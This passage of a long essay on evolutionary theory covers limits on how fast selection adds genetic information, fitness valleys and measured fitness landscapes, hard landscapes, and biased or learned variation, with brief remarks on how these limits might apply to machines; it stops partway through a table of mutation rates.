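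Products are less of a problem for MacKay than this suggests. The logarithm of a product is a sum, and ranking a population by fitness or by its logarithm puts the same individuals in the worst half. A contribution of zero would be an exception, but selection removes individuals with a dead enzyme at once, so the remaining variation consists mostly of smaller differences. MacKay also assumed less than Worden implies. He assumed only that fitness is roughly additive across the small differences that exist within a population at one time, which could be true even though a random string of DNA would never make a working protein.

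Stronger interactions do matter. In one of his simulations, MacKay arranged 2,000 bits in pairs, and a pair contributed to fitness only if its two bits differed. The sexual population at first improved more slowly than the asexual one, because shuffling separated bits that worked well together. It overtook later because it was better at removing harmful mutations. This result contradicts Worden's claim that the fast increase survived all of MacKay's variations unchanged.

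Worden also gives an example in which a new sense organ requires 40 bits of information and raises fitness by 20%. Since 40 bits will almost never come together by chance, he divides the task into ten stages of four bits, each worth 2%. One individual in sixteen has the right four bits for the first stage by luck, and with a 2% advantage these individuals take about 130 generations to become half the population. Ten stages take 1,300 generations, which gives 0.03 bits per generation. He can think of no way for sex to speed this up, because the time a variant takes to spread follows from simple arithmetic.

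Worden's arithmetic is right for one stage, but the total of 1,300 generations assumes that the stages come one after another. If each set of four bits gives its 2% advantage regardless of the others, a sexual population can spread all ten sets at once. If the four bits of each set also sit far apart, recombination keeps breaking up the good sets, and each bit has a smaller advantage at first because it helps only individuals that happen to have the other three. Even then, in a large population, each of the ten complete sets reaches half the individuals in about the same 300 generations. A thousand such sets would take no longer, and the population would gain more than ten bits per generation. However, if each stage is useless until the one before it is complete, the process does take 1,300 generations, and sex hardly helps.

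Worden also argues that MacKay's rate is absurd because a species with a genome of a million bits could acquire the whole 40-bit organ in one generation, but this does not follow from the model. Starting from random genomes, one generation would add about 300 good bits to the average individual, but they would be spread over the whole genome, so the share of good versions at each place would rise only from 50% to 50.03%. Any particular 40 places would take about 2,500 generations to become perfect, the same time as the rest of the genome.

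Worden's limit is therefore not a general law, and MacKay's rate of √*G* applies to favourable conditions. Where a real species falls between them depends on how many independent improvements can spread at the same time.

### A bound for any population

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a limit that doesn't require additive fitness. They start from a more general definition of information. Imagine that many identical populations evolve under the same conditions, some with selection and some without it. Chance will lead them to different outcomes, but selection makes some outcomes more likely. The information that selection has added is the divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

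*D* = Σ *ψ*(*u*) log<sub>2</sub>[*ψ*(*u*)/*φ*(*u*)]

Here *ψ*(*u*) is the probability of outcome *u* with selection, *φ*(*u*) is its probability without selection, and the sum runs over all outcomes. If selection determines which of the four DNA bases sits at each of *n* places and leaves the rest of the genome to chance, *D* is 2*n* bits. An outcome can be the state of a whole population, the genotype of one individual or a trait. The information in traits cannot exceed the information in genotypes, which cannot exceed the information in the state of the population. A limit for the population is therefore also a limit for traits, which are Worden's concern.

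Different definitions of information give different rates for the same process. In MacKay's model with 1,000 bits, the first round of selection adds more than 20 bits by the measure he took from Kimura. It adds about half a bit by the measure of Hledík and colleagues, because raising the share of good bits at each place from 50% to 51% makes the genomes only slightly less random. The total by this second measure is about 28 bits after ten generations. Both measures reach 1,000 bits at the end, so the average over the whole process is 12.5 bits per generation by either definition.

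The general limit is

gain in *D* per generation ≤ *k* × *N* × *C*

where *N* is the population size and *k* is the number of parents that selection picks for each child (one without sex, two with it). *C* is the cost of selection, which measures how much fitness varies within the population. To calculate it, one divides each genotype's fitness by the population average to get *w*, multiplies *w* log<sub>2</sub>(*w*) by the genotype's share of the population, and adds up the results. When half the population dies for genetic reasons, the survivors have *w* = 2 and the rest have *w* = 0, so *C* is exactly one bit. This is the old speed limit, and the new one is higher by a factor of *kN*. For a thousand individuals with sex it comes to 2,000 bits per generation, although few populations would get anywhere near that.

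The factor *N* appears because of genetic drift. A variant that starts as a single copy has a 1/*N* chance of reaching fixation even without selection. To make fixation certain, a breeder would have to let only the carrier reproduce. That takes log<sub>2</sub>(*N*) bits of selection and adds the same amount of information, a ratio of one to one. A very small advantage adds much less information, but the selection it requires falls even more, and Hledík and colleagues show that each bit of selection can then add up to *N* bits of information. When selection is strong, most of it goes into making the variant spread quickly, which doesn't affect where the population ends up. When selection is weak, drift causes most of the change in the variant's frequency, and selection only shifts the odds of fixation. Kimura and Worden derived tighter limits because they treated evolution as deterministic,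 so that selection had to produce every change in frequency.

The same holds for keeping information that the population already has. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 genes, free recombination, and a mutation rate of one in 2,000 per gene. Each good version of a gene raised fitness by only 1%, so in such a small population chance mostly decided the fate of any single gene. A typical gene carried only 0.088 bits, which means that about 67% of its copies were good instead of 50%. But together the 1,000 genes held 88 bits. Fewer than one in 10<sup>26</sup> random genomes would have as many good versions. Maintaining this information took 0.0012 bits of selection per generation. With the same amount of selection, strong selection, which removes every harmful mutation as soon as it appears, could have maintained less than two bits.

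Hledík and colleagues calculate that a population of ten thousand could in theory acquire 600 million bits, a tenth of what the human genome could hold, in about a million generations. They think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and therefore inefficient, and some probably reversed earlier changes, which uses up selection without adding information.

### Populations that never mix

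In the same simulations, populations without recombination maintained less information at any given cost. Watkins had already calculated how much less in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, using a story about two geneticists. Alice is in prison and can send messages to Bob only by breeding fruit flies in her cell. On an agreed day she releases the flies, and Bob catches one and reads its genome. The longest message Alice can reliably send measures how much information selection can put into each fly.

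With sex and a mutation rate of *u* per place in the genome, the limit in Watkins's model is about 0.11/*u*<sup>2</sup> bits, or some 115,000 bits at one mutation per thousand places. Alice reaches this limit only if she spreads her message over a very long genome, so that selection biases each place just slightly. Without sex, the limit is of the order of ln(*N*)/*u*, however severely Alice selects. The population size *N* appears only inside a logarithm, as it does in Desai and Fisher's formula for the speed of adaptation. Leaving aside constant factors, Alice would need something like 10<sup>50</sup> asexual flies to match a few hundred sexual ones at this mutation rate.

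Populations can benefit from exchanging genes without full sexual reproduction. Cohen, Kessler and Levine modelled bacteria that sometimes replace one of their genes with a copy from their surroundings, in *Analytic approach to the evolutionary effects of genetic exchange*. Fitness is again the number of good genes. The speed of evolution rises slowly with population size and then levels off. With 1,000 genes, it levels off at a population of about two trillion for one combined rate of gene uptake and mutation, but at only about 1,200 for twice that rate. A moderate amount of exchange can therefore make up for having a far smaller population.

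### What one would need to know about machines

These limits apply only to the information that selection adds. Hledík and colleagues define that information by comparing evolution with and without selection, keeping everything else the same, including where the variants come from. If machines produce their variants by learning, the information gained by learning is present in both cases, so the limits don't restrict it. Such machines could change very quickly while selection added only a few bits. Four quantities would help to estimate how many bits selection adds.

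One factor is the size of the population, which is easy to overestimate because the number of different variants that compete matters more than the number of copies. Selection cannot choose between a million identical copies of a program. If a company trains five versions of a system and installs the best one on a million computers, it has made one choice out of five, which adds at most log<sub>2</sub>(5), or 2.3 bits.

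The amount of variation in fitness also matters, and it may differ greatly between software and animals. If half of a population has a 3% advantage, *C* is about 0.00016 bits per generation. If half of it gets copied ten times as often as the rest, *C* is 0.56 bits, about 3,500 times as much. Only differences in copying that come from the programs themselves count, since luck and advertising add no information about which program is better. But a high *C* has a drawback. Hledík and colleagues note that in artificial breeding and genetic algorithms, selection beyond a certain strength may speed up the immediate response but reduces the long-term one, because the population loses diversity.

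The rate for machines would also depend on how often parts from different lineages end up in the same machine. If every new system descends from a single predecessor, the limits for populations without sex apply, and the benefit of adding variants grows only logarithmically. If developers routinely take components from many projects, their systems are closer to Cohen and colleagues' bacteria. Mixing matters most while there is still much to improve. In MacKay's simulations, sexual individuals soon overtook asexual ones while fitness was rising quickly, but asexual individuals could take over once fitness had peaked and mutations were rare. Because computers copy with very few errors, machines would need mixing mainly to find improvements and much less to remove damage.

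Mixing helps more when the effects of the parts are closer to additive. Where a change helps only in combination with several others, mixing tends to break up the combinations that selection has just favoured. A program assembled from random lines of two others would almost never run. But a faster sorting routine usually remains an improvement when someone replaces the routine that displays the results, provided that the two exchange data in a fixed format. MacKay expected evolution to favour genomes whose parts interact weakly, because they improved faster in his simulations, and engineers may get a similar benefit from modular design. Watkins suggested that genetic algorithms might adapt better if they spread information thinly over very long genomes, but he did not know how to design such an encoding.

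## Does evolution get stuck on local peaks?

When Sewall Wright introduced the fitness landscape in 1932, he already worried that populations would get stuck on local peaks. If the effects of genes depend on one another, a landscape may have an enormous number of peaks, most of them low, and selection would probably leave a population on one of the low ones. Wright therefore thought that species needed migration and genetic drift to move between peaks, as Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026) recount in their review, *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*. For most of the next eighty years biologists had only models to go on, because nobody could measure the fitness of enough genotypes to see what a real landscape looked like.

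Biologists call a landscape rugged if it has several peaks, or if a mutation that helps some genotypes harms others. If every mutation has some effect, a landscape can have two peaks only if it contains a pair of mutations that are each harmful alone but helpful once the other is present. But finding such pairs doesn't prove that there is a second peak. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2022 result which implies that a landscape with very many genes could have only one peak even if almost every pair interacted this way, because some third change would always lead uphill.

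### Crossing a valley

The two-gene valley described earlier is the simplest trap. The genotype *ab* has a fitness of 1.00, *Ab* and *aB* have 0.97, and *AB* has 1.08. Valleys like this occur inside molecules. *How Often Do Protein Genes Navigate Valleys of Low Fitness?* gives the example of paired nucleotides in an RNA molecule. Changing the G in a G-C pair to a C breaks the pair, and then changing the original C to a G restores it.

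In a small population, a harmful mutation can spread to every member by chance, which is called drift. Once everyone is *Ab*, gene *B* is an improvement that selection can favour. By Kimura's formula, a mutation that reduces its carriers' fitness by 3% has about a 1 in 6,500 chance of taking over a population of 100, compared with 1 in 100 for a mutation with no effect. In a population of 1,000, the chance for the harmful mutation falls below one in 10<sup>27</sup>, so drift helps only very small populations get past this first step.

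Larger populations can also get across by what biologists call stochastic tunnelling. The harmful single mutants never take over, but a few are usually around, and one may produce a double mutant before its line dies out. A line that shrinks by 3% per generation contains 1 + 0.97 + 0.97<sup>2</sup> + …, or about 33 individuals in total. With an error rate of one in a hundred million per site, each has a 10<sup>−8</sup> chance of picking up the second mutation, and a double mutant has about a 14% chance of surviving its first generations. So roughly one line in 21 million succeeds. A population of a million starts a new single-mutant line every 50 generations, so the average wait is about a billion generations. It would take ten times as long for both mutations just to arise in the same newborn.

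In general, if each single mutation costs δ, the error rate per site is *µ* and a double mutant survives with probability π, the wait is about

δ / (2*Nµ*<sup>2</sup>π)

generations. The table gives the average wait in this valley for four population sizes, counting both drift and tunnelling. The higher error rate is roughly that of some RNA viruses.

| Population size | Error rate 1 in 100 million | Error rate 1 in 100,000 |
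|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 billion generations | 3 million generations |
| 250 | 3 trillion generations | 4 million generations |
| 10,000 | 100 billion generations | 100,000 generations |
| 1,000,000 | 1 billion generations | 1,000 generations |

The wait is longest at an intermediate size, where the population is too large to cross the valley by drift and too small to produce many double mutants. Ochs and Desai (2014), in *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*, give a formula for the size above which tunnelling takes over, which is about 230 individuals in this example at the lower error rate. They also studied populations that can either cross a valley or take an immediate improvement that leads to a dead end. Populations of intermediate size were the most likely to take the dead end.

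The mutation rate matters more than population size because it is squared in the formula. In large populations, a thousandfold increase in the mutation rate shortens the wait a millionfold. The table gives the wait for one particular pair of mutations. If a thousand different pairs would each bring a similar benefit, the first success comes a thousand times sooner.

Wider valleys take much longer to cross. Daniel Weissman and colleagues showed in 2009 that a population can also tunnel through several harmful intermediates, again above some critical size. *Stochastic individual-bases models* (2026) gives a crossing rate proportional to the population size times *µ*<sup>*L*</sup>, where *L* is the number of mutations needed. If the benefit in the example required three mutations and every partial combination reduced fitness by 3%, a population of a million would wait about 10<sup>15</sup> generations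 at the lower error rate, a million times longer than if it required two. At the higher rate it would wait about a million generations.

*Crossing a fitness valley in a changing environment* (2025) adds that a crossing is very rare but quick once it happens. The population spends almost all of its time on the old peak, so a long period without change is not evidence that it will stay there. The paper also considers alternating conditions, in which an intermediate that is harmful on average may still grow for a while in one phase. This growth makes the next mutation more likely to arise in time.

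Crossings may also become rarer as evolution proceeds. In a model with many genes that interact in pairs, Guo and colleagues found in 2019 that a population tunnelled from one peak to another, with longer and longer waits between hops. Fitness kept rising, but only in proportion to the logarithm of time. The population spent most of that time waiting for a rare combination of mutations to appear, which is a different delay from the time a mutation takes to spread.

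### What measured landscapes look like

Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues (2006) made one of the first measurements, in *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*. They studied a bacterial gene for an enzyme that breaks down antibiotics. Five mutations together raise resistance to the antibiotic cefotaxime. In their tests, the concentration needed to stop the bacteria rose from 0.088 to 4,100 micrograms per millilitre. The team built all 32 combinations of the five mutations and measured the resistance of each.

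Five mutations can occur in 120 orders. Only 18 of these orders raise resistance at every step, because some mutations help only after others. Selection cannot follow the other 102. One mutation makes the enzyme better at destroying cefotaxime but less stable and more likely to clump. A second mutation restores stability. It doesn't benefit the original enzyme, but after the first mutation it raises resistance from 1.4 to 32. Weinreich and colleagues estimate that half of all populations would follow just four of the 18 orders, or two if mutations with larger benefits are more likely to spread.

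The landscape in this experiment has a single peak, although people sometimes cite the experiment as evidence that evolution gets stuck. From each of the 31 other combinations, at least one of the five mutations increases resistance, so a population limited to these mutations can keep increasing its resistance until it reaches the peak. Interactions between the mutations made evolution more predictable but didn't stop it. However, the experiment covered only five sites with two versions each, and a landscape that small has little room for other peaks.

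In 2023, Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues published a much larger landscape in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*. They edited nine DNA letters in the *E. coli* gene for DHFR, the enzyme targeted by the antibiotic trimethoprim. Nine letters with four possibilities each give 262,144 versions. They grew bacteria with all these versions together in the drug and counted each version before and after by sequencing, which let them estimate the fitness of 99.7% of them. About 93% of the versions didn't produce a working enzyme.

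This landscape has 514 peaks, about as many as one would expect if fitness were random. Only 74 of them are high, and 408 have lower fitness than the normal gene. Papkou and colleagues simulated a million populations that started from random versions of the gene and moved uphill, one mutation at a time, until they reached a peak. Still, 76.5% of the populations ended on a high peak, after fewer than six steps on average. They also simulated 2,600 populations with realistic sizes and mutation rates, in which different mutants could compete. Of these, 73.1% reached a high peak within 100,000 generations, most of them in under 10,000.

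Few populations get stuck on low peaks because few uphill paths lead there. Uphill paths lead to a typical low peak from only 28 versions, and to a typical high peak from 69% of all versions. An average version has about 1,200 shortest uphill paths to high peaks and two to low ones. Still, almost a quarter of the simulated populations stopped before reaching a high peak. The landscape also covers only a tiny part of one gene, where a single position matters a great deal, since nearly every working version has one of two similar amino acids there. Papkou and colleagues point out that populations may get stuck more often in other stretches of DNA.

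Later work makes the evidence from uphill paths look weaker. Oros and Krug calculated in 2026 that, in a random landscape with four letters and very long genomes, uphill paths lead to an average peak from about 53% of all genotypes. A peak can therefore have a very large catchment area even where fitness is random. These areas overlap, so a population that could reach a high peak may climb a lower one instead. Li and Zhang compared several measured and theoretical landscapes in 2025 and found that higher peaks generally have larger catchment areas, but this does not guarantee that populations reach them. The strongest evidence from the DHFR landscape is therefore where the simulated populations ended up, rather than the number of uphill paths.

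The number of peaks is an unreliable guide as well. In some models where each gene interacts with only a few others, there are few peaks, but the interactions block every long uphill path. Srivastava and colleagues propose to measure the outcome directly. Their "navigational ruggedness" is

1 − Σ *P*(peak) × *f*(peak)

where *P* is the probability that a population ends on a given peak, *f* is that peak's fitness divided by the fitness of the highest peak, and the sum runs over all peaks. In the two-gene valley, a population that starts from a random genotype and moves uphill has an even chance of ending at *ab* or *AB*. The lower peak has 93% of the fitness of the higher one, so the measure comes to 0.037. Half the populations get stuck, but the average loss is under 4%. Whether a population is on the best peak matters less than how much better the best peak is.

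### Why many dimensions help

A drawing of a landscape has two horizontal directions, but a genome has as many directions as there are possible single changes. Peaks are much rarer as a result, because a population that can't climb in one direction often can in another. If the fitness of every genotype is random, a genotype with *n* neighbours has a 1/(*n* + 1) chance of being a peak, because it must be the fittest of a group of *n* + 1 and each member is equally likely to be the fittest. The chance is one in three for a genotype with two genes in two versions, one in 28 for nine DNA letters, and one in 3,001 for a gene of 1,000 letters.

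The peaks that remain also tend to be higher, because each must be fitter than more neighbours. If fitness values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average height of a peak with *n* neighbours is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 0.75 for two neighbours and 0.97 for 27. But the effect depends on how fitness is distributed. When Srivastava and colleagues drew the values from a bell curve, which produces a few exceptionally high ones, adding more versions of each gene left simulated populations further below the best peak. Having many dimensions helps a population avoid very poor peaks more than it helps it reach the best one.

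Another benefit of a large genotype space is that many genotypes produce the same phenotype, meaning the organism's traits. If single mutations connect many of these genotypes, they form a neutral network, and a population can drift along it without losing fitness. In the genetic code, for example, CTT and CTG both code for the amino acid leucine. Glutamine is two mutations away from CTT, but after a silent change to CTG, it takes only one more mutation to reach CAG, which codes for glutamine.

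A population can drift across level ground much faster than it can cross a valley. If *Ab* and *aB* in the earlier example were exactly as fit as *ab*, the average wait in a population of a million would fall from a billion generations to about a million, because single-mutant lines would last longer and grow larger before dying out. Real mutations are rarely exactly neutral, and in populations as large as those of *E. coli*, selection can act even on silent mutations. But when Papkou and colleagues treated fitness differences below 5% as neutral, the high peaks were still accessible, though by longer routes.

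In 2022, Sam Greenbury, Ard Louis and Sebastian Ahnert tested how much neutral networks help. They took three realistic models of how genotypes produce phenotypes and gave each phenotype a random fitness, with a randomly chosen one as the fittest. Srivastava and colleagues report that the structure of these models made uphill or level paths to the fittest phenotype much easier to find, even though similar phenotypes did not tend to have similar fitness. For functional RNA molecules, simulated populations also tended to follow these paths. According to a later study, this is because a neutral network under random fitness is a peak with probability 1/(*ε* + 1), where *ε* is the number of other networks that one mutation can reach from it. A large network usually borders many others, so it is seldom a peak.

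The networks differ greatly in size. According to *Entropic contribution to phenotype fitness* (2023), a small fraction of phenotypes accounts for most of the genotypes in many models. A population can wander for a very long time in a large network before it finds a rare way out. In one simulation with biomorphs, the branching figures that Richard Dawkins invented to illustrate evolution, 32% of the populations were still wandering after a million steps and 68% had stopped on a local peak. Very few reached the best figure, although paths to it existed. Each mutation in that model could change a gene by only one unit, which left fewer ways around an obstacle.

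### A nerve that takes the long way round

The recurrent laryngeal nerve connects the brain to the voice box. It leaves the brain as part of a larger nerve, runs down past the voice box into the chest, loops under a large artery near the heart, and comes back up the neck. In a giraffe the detour is several metres long. In fish, which have no neck, the corresponding nerve takes a fairly direct route past the arteries of the gills. In the descendants of early fish, the artery pulled the nerve along as necks grew longer and the heart moved down.

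At each stage, the nerve to the voice box became slightly longer and still worked. To take a direct route, the nerve would have to pass on the other side of the artery in the embryo, and small shifts can't get it there because it can't pass through the artery. In fewer than one person in a hundred, the nerve on the right side does run straight to the voice box, but this happens because the artery that normally pulls it down has developed in the wrong place.

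The recurrent laryngeal nerve is good evidence that evolution by small steps can leave an obvious flaw in place for hundreds of millions of years, but weaker evidence that the flaw matters. Giraffes can swallow and make sounds, and the extra nerve tissue probably takes little energy to maintain, so even if a repair occasionally appeared, its advantage might be too small for it to spread. Flaws that are both harmful and impossible to repair in small steps would be more serious, but they are harder to identify, since a species with such a flaw may have died out or lost the organ altogether.

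### Peaks that are too far away

Kaznatcheev (2019) argues in *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* that on some landscapes a population cannot reach even a poor peak in a realistic time. He calls these landscapes hard, and calls a landscape easy if a population finds a peak in a moderate number of steps.

An uphill path to a fitness peak can be longer than it needs to be. Suppose there are three genes, and fitness rises along the path *abc* → *Abc* → *ABc* → *ABC* → *aBC*, while the other three genotypes are less fit than all of these. The peak, *aBC*, differs from *abc* in only two genes, but a population that starts at *abc* and always moves uphill needs four steps, because it has to gain *A* and later lose it. With seven genes, such a path can take 50 steps. The longest path grows exponentially with the number of genes, so with a few hundred genes no population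 could finish it.

Simple interactions between genes are enough to produce these paths, as Kaznatcheev (2013) proved in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*. He used the NK model, in which each gene's contribution to fitness depends on its own version and on those of *K* other genes. Even with *K* = 2, some landscapes have starting points from which every uphill path is exponentially long. His 2019 paper describes a landscape with a single peak and only 120 genes. A population on it that took one step every second, always to the fittest available mutant, would need longer than the time since the Big Bang to reach the peak.

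A population on such a path becomes fitter at every step and can continue to do so for as long as anyone could observe it, so it is not trapped. Kaznatcheev thinks this explains how evolution can be open-ended even on a finite landscape. A cleverer search method would not necessarily help. His 2013 proof extends to all evolutionary dynamics, including ones that do not always move uphill. If a widely held assumption of computer science is correct, no efficient procedure, including one an engineer runs on a computer, can find a peak on every landscape with *K* = 2.

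The proofs concern the worst landscapes the model allows, and nobody knows how common these are in nature. Kaznatcheev calls this an open empirical question, and Srivastava and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about real populations from simplified models. In the DHFR landscape, the shortest uphill route to a high peak averaged 6.65 mutations, compared with 6.06 if every direct route had been open. The difference is small, but nine DNA letters are too few to reveal exponential growth in the length of the route. Lenski's bacteria kept gaining fitness for tens of thousands of generations, which is consistent with a hard landscape but also with an easy one that has a very large number of small improvements.

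### What "local" rules out

A better design is out of reach in practice only if it needs several changes together, every partial version is harmful, and no neutral or indirect route leads around the valley. Even then, the limit is a matter of degree, because the time needed to cross the valley varies between populations. A large population of viruses can cross a valley that would trap a small population of mammals for longer than the Earth will exist. Recombination usually speeds evolution up, but here it can hinder the crossing. When a rare *AB* individual mates with a common *ab* one, their offspring may be *Ab* and *aB*, which each have only one of the two changes.

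A peak also traps a population only as long as the conditions that created it persist. When the environment changes, a former valley may become a slope that the population can climb. Genomes grow too, which adds directions that the old landscape did not have. If a copying error duplicates a gene, one copy can keep doing the original job while the other accumulates changes that would have been harmful before, so a valley can become level ground.

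Measured fitness landscapes contain many local peaks, but populations often miss them, and those that get stuck may lose little. Local search therefore probably rules out far fewer designs than the picture of a climber on a foggy mountain suggests. The designs it does rule out are mostly reorganisations of parts that already depend on each other, such as the nerve and the artery or the layout of the retina.

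Programs have many parts that must change together. If a programmer changes the format in which a program saves its files but not the part that opens them, or the reverse, the program stops working. A process that made random changes one at a time would therefore have to cross a valley. But the programmer changes both parts before anyone runs the new version, so selection among finished versions crosses it in one step. The number of steps needed to cross a valley depends on how many changes a new variant can contain, which for machines depends on what produces the variants.

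## Is the variation that selection works on blind?

New variants of living things begin as mutations. Biologists call mutations random, meaning that a mutation doesn't become more likely because it would be useful. Bacteria under stress, for example, may make more copying errors of every kind, but the errors that would save them don't become a larger share of the total. Some mutations are still more likely than others. In human DNA, a C just before a G mutates about ten times as often as the average letter.

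Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück tested this in 1943. They grew many separate cultures of *E. coli*, each from a few cells, and then exposed every culture to a virus that kills the bacteria. If contact with the virus had caused resistance, each cell would have had the same small chance of becoming resistant, and the cultures would have had similar numbers of survivors. Instead, many cultures had no survivors, while a few had dozens or more. The resistance mutations must have arisen before exposure, when they were useless. A mutation five divisions before exposure left 32 resistant cells, while one just before exposure left a single cell.

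### Random, biased and directed variation

Variation is biased when some variants arise more often than others, and directed when variants arise because they would help in the current conditions. A C before a G has a high mutation rate, which is a bias, but the rate doesn't depend on whether the mutation would be useful. The nearest thing to directed variation in nature is probably the CRISPR system of bacteria. When a virus attacks, some bacteria insert a piece of its DNA into their own genome, which helps them and their descendants recognise that virus. But CRISPR evolved through ordinary mutation and selection, and it solves one kind of problem that bacteria have faced for a very long time.

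Mutations can be blind even though the traits they produce are biased. Genes control how a body grows, and random changes to growth produce some bodies more often than others. *Disentangling variational bias*, by Cai, Melo and colleagues, cites growing evidence against the common assumption in population genetics that mutations spread traits evenly in all directions. *Developmental bias and evolution*, from Extended Evolutionary Synthesis, mentions measurements of the sex organs of nematode worms, the eyespots of butterflies and the teeth of mammals. In each case, some forms appear often while others that look possible never appear, and evolution seems to have moved in the directions that development allowed.

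These measurements do not show that the bias is useful. Development may only limit what selection can do. Earlier selection may instead have shaped development so that random mutations now produce useful traits more often than they otherwise would, and this possibility is more interesting for Ellen's argument.

### How the past shapes new variants

Gene duplication is the simplest example. Humans tell red from green with two light-sensitive proteins, whose genes lie side by side on the X chromosome. Both descend from a single gene that a copying error duplicated in an ancestor of apes and Old World monkeys. One copy then changed until its protein responded to a different colour. A random string of DNA would almost never code for a working light sensor, but the duplicate did so from the start because it copied a gene that selection had already preserved.

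The duplication also affects which mutations happen now. When chromosomes exchange segments, the two similar genes sometimes line up wrongly, so one child gets an extra copy and another lacks one. This misalignment is a common cause of red-green colour blindness. Here the species' history has biased its mutations, but towards harmful ones.

Modular development lets one mutation change a whole structure. In 1995, researchers in Switzerland switched on a single gene, *eyeless*, in parts of fruit fly larvae where it is normally off. The flies grew extra eyes on their legs, wings and antennae. The gene acts as a switch, starting a long chain of other genes that build an eye. The extra eyes didn't help the flies, but a random change to such a switch can move or repeat a complete organ, which random changes to individual cells could never do. Modules also limit damage, since a change to one part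 of the body can leave the others unchanged.

Development can also tie traits together. The World Economic Forum's *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?* (2016) uses limb lengths as an example. If each leg varies independently, a taller animal needs a separate change for each one, and an animal with one long leg is worse off. This is the kind of wide valley that could hold up a population of a million for 10<sup>15</sup> generations or more. If one gene affects all four legs, a single mutation is enough, and with an error rate of one in a hundred million it arises about once every hundred generations. But an animal with long front legs and short back legs then becomes harder to evolve.

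There is some evidence that selection creates and removes such ties. Svensson et al. (2021) cite work on stickleback fish, in which predators favour certain combinations of behaviour and those behaviours have become more closely linked. They also cite domesticated animals in which personality traits that were strongly linked in their ancestors have become decoupled. But selection does not explain every pattern. Dochtermann, Klock and colleagues compared genetic variation in 60 species and found that it was not distributed as the dominant evolutionary models predict.

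### Evolution as a learning algorithm

Watson and Szathmáry (2016) go further in *How Can Evolution Learn?*, arguing that evolution may be able to learn from past environments in more than a metaphorical sense. Learning theory explains how many small adjustments, each in response to past success or failure, can lead to good behaviour in new situations. They base their claim on formal results that, they argue, now connect evolution to the same principles. Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015) had set out the programme at greater length in *Evolutionary Connectionism*, starting from the premise that the mechanisms of variation, selection and inheritance themselves evolve.

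The clearest case is gene regulation. Genes produce molecules that turn other genes up or down, and these influences form a network of stronger and weaker connections. Suppose two genes control two traits that are always either useful together or harmful together. A mutation that makes the first gene activate the second then helps in every environment, so the connection grows stronger. If the traits are useful together only half the time, the same mutation helps in some environments and does harm in others, so the connection stays weak. Over many generations, the strength of each connection comes to reflect how often the two traits were useful together. Some artificial neural networks learn in the same way, by strengthening the connections between units that are active at the same time.

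Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, tested whether this kind of memory could help in environments that a population had never met. They simulated an insect-like creature with four body parts, such as wings and antennae. Each part consisted of four traits, and only two of its sixteen possible states were ever useful, roughly "present" and "absent". Eight combinations of parts made up the full set of targets, and each environment rewarded one of them. The creature's fitness was

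½(1 + *m*) − *λc*

where *m* measures how well the adult matched the current target, from −1 to 1, *c* is the cost of the connections in its gene network, and *λ* is the weight of that cost. A mutation survived only if it raised fitness in the current environment.

Selection favoured only three of the eight targets, one at a time. In the main runs, each target lasted 20,000 generations and the cycle of three ran 150 times, for nine million generations in all. Kouvaris and colleagues then kept the evolved network fixed, gave it 5,000 random starting patterns, and recorded which adult bodies developed. This shows which bodies random variation produces without selection.

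The results depended on how fast the environment changed. When the target changed every two generations, the network produced a single compromise body that matched none of the three targets. When it changed every four million generations, the network produced only the first. At 40,000 generations, it produced all three and occasionally three new members of the set, but it did not produce all eight members at any speed of change.

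The reason was over-fitting, which in machine learning means that a system memorises its examples and loses the general pattern. With no penalty on connections, the network's match to the full set of targets improved at first and then got worse, while its match to the three familiar targets kept improving. Random noise in the targets delayed the decline, and a penalty mainly on strong connections prevented it, but neither enabled the network to produce the full set. With a penalty that favoured fewer connections, the network produced all eight targets, including five it had never been exposed to, and adapted to new targets faster than the other networks.

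Engineers use the same remedies against over-fitting, so the experiment supports the analogy with learning. But the designers chose future targets with the same parts as the past ones, and a penalty on the number of connections suits a problem whose parts vary independently. A fairly wide range of values worked for *λ*, the strength of the penalty, but at 0.4 the network learned nothing. Success also reduced the variety of bodies the creature could produce from 16 bits to four, one for each part. If a later environment had rewarded half a wing, the network would have been less prepared for it than before it evolved.

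### Selection without foresight

A standard objection from biologists is that selection lacks foresight, so it cannot favour evolvability, the ability to produce useful variants, for its later benefits. Selection may even reduce evolvability, since a well-adapted parent does best now if its offspring are exactly like it.

Kouvaris and colleagues accept the premise, and their simulation is consistent with it. Each connection spread or disappeared according to its effect on fitness at the time. The fitness penalty for connections was immediate too, as it is in *E. coli*, which has to use resources to make regulatory proteins. The ability to produce new targets was a by-product. Similarly, a network trained on old photographs can recognise a face in a new one without any information about the future, because new faces have much in common with old ones. The reply is sound, but it explains only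 how evolvability can arise. In the same simulation without a penalty for connections, selection can also wear evolvability away.

Selection can favour evolvability more directly if whole lineages compete for long enough. Barnett et al. (2025) made populations of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* evolve back and forth between two states, and a lineage's success depended on its ability to switch. One lineage evolved a short repeated sequence in a regulatory gene. Cells easily miscopy such repeats, so mutations could turn the gene off and on again. According to the Max Planck Society's *Adaptation with foresight*, this spot mutated up to 10,000 times faster than it did in the original lineage.

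The word "foresight" in that title is too strong. The switch mutates just as readily in a cell that is already in the right state, so the variation is biased but not directed. Selection favoured the repeat because earlier members of the lineage had needed to switch many times, and lineages that switched poorly had lost. If the environment had stopped changing, the repeat would have kept producing badly adapted offspring.

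### Why mutation rates are low

Ellen uses mutation rates as evidence that random change is a poor way to improve working code. Ellen asks why genomes did not evolve to allow more copying errors if more mutations increased fitness. Ellen cites Yudkowsky's figure of one error per hundred million bases per generation, and associates rates of one in a million and above with single-celled organisms and RNA viruses.

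The table compares measured mutation rates. The *E. coli* figure comes from *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast*, which lists 0.00083 mutations per functional genome of about four million bases. The range for animals comes from *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type in an animal species?* (de Manuel, Przeworski and colleagues, 2026).

| | Errors per base per generation | New mutations per genome copy |
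|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | about 1 in 5 billion | about 0.001 |
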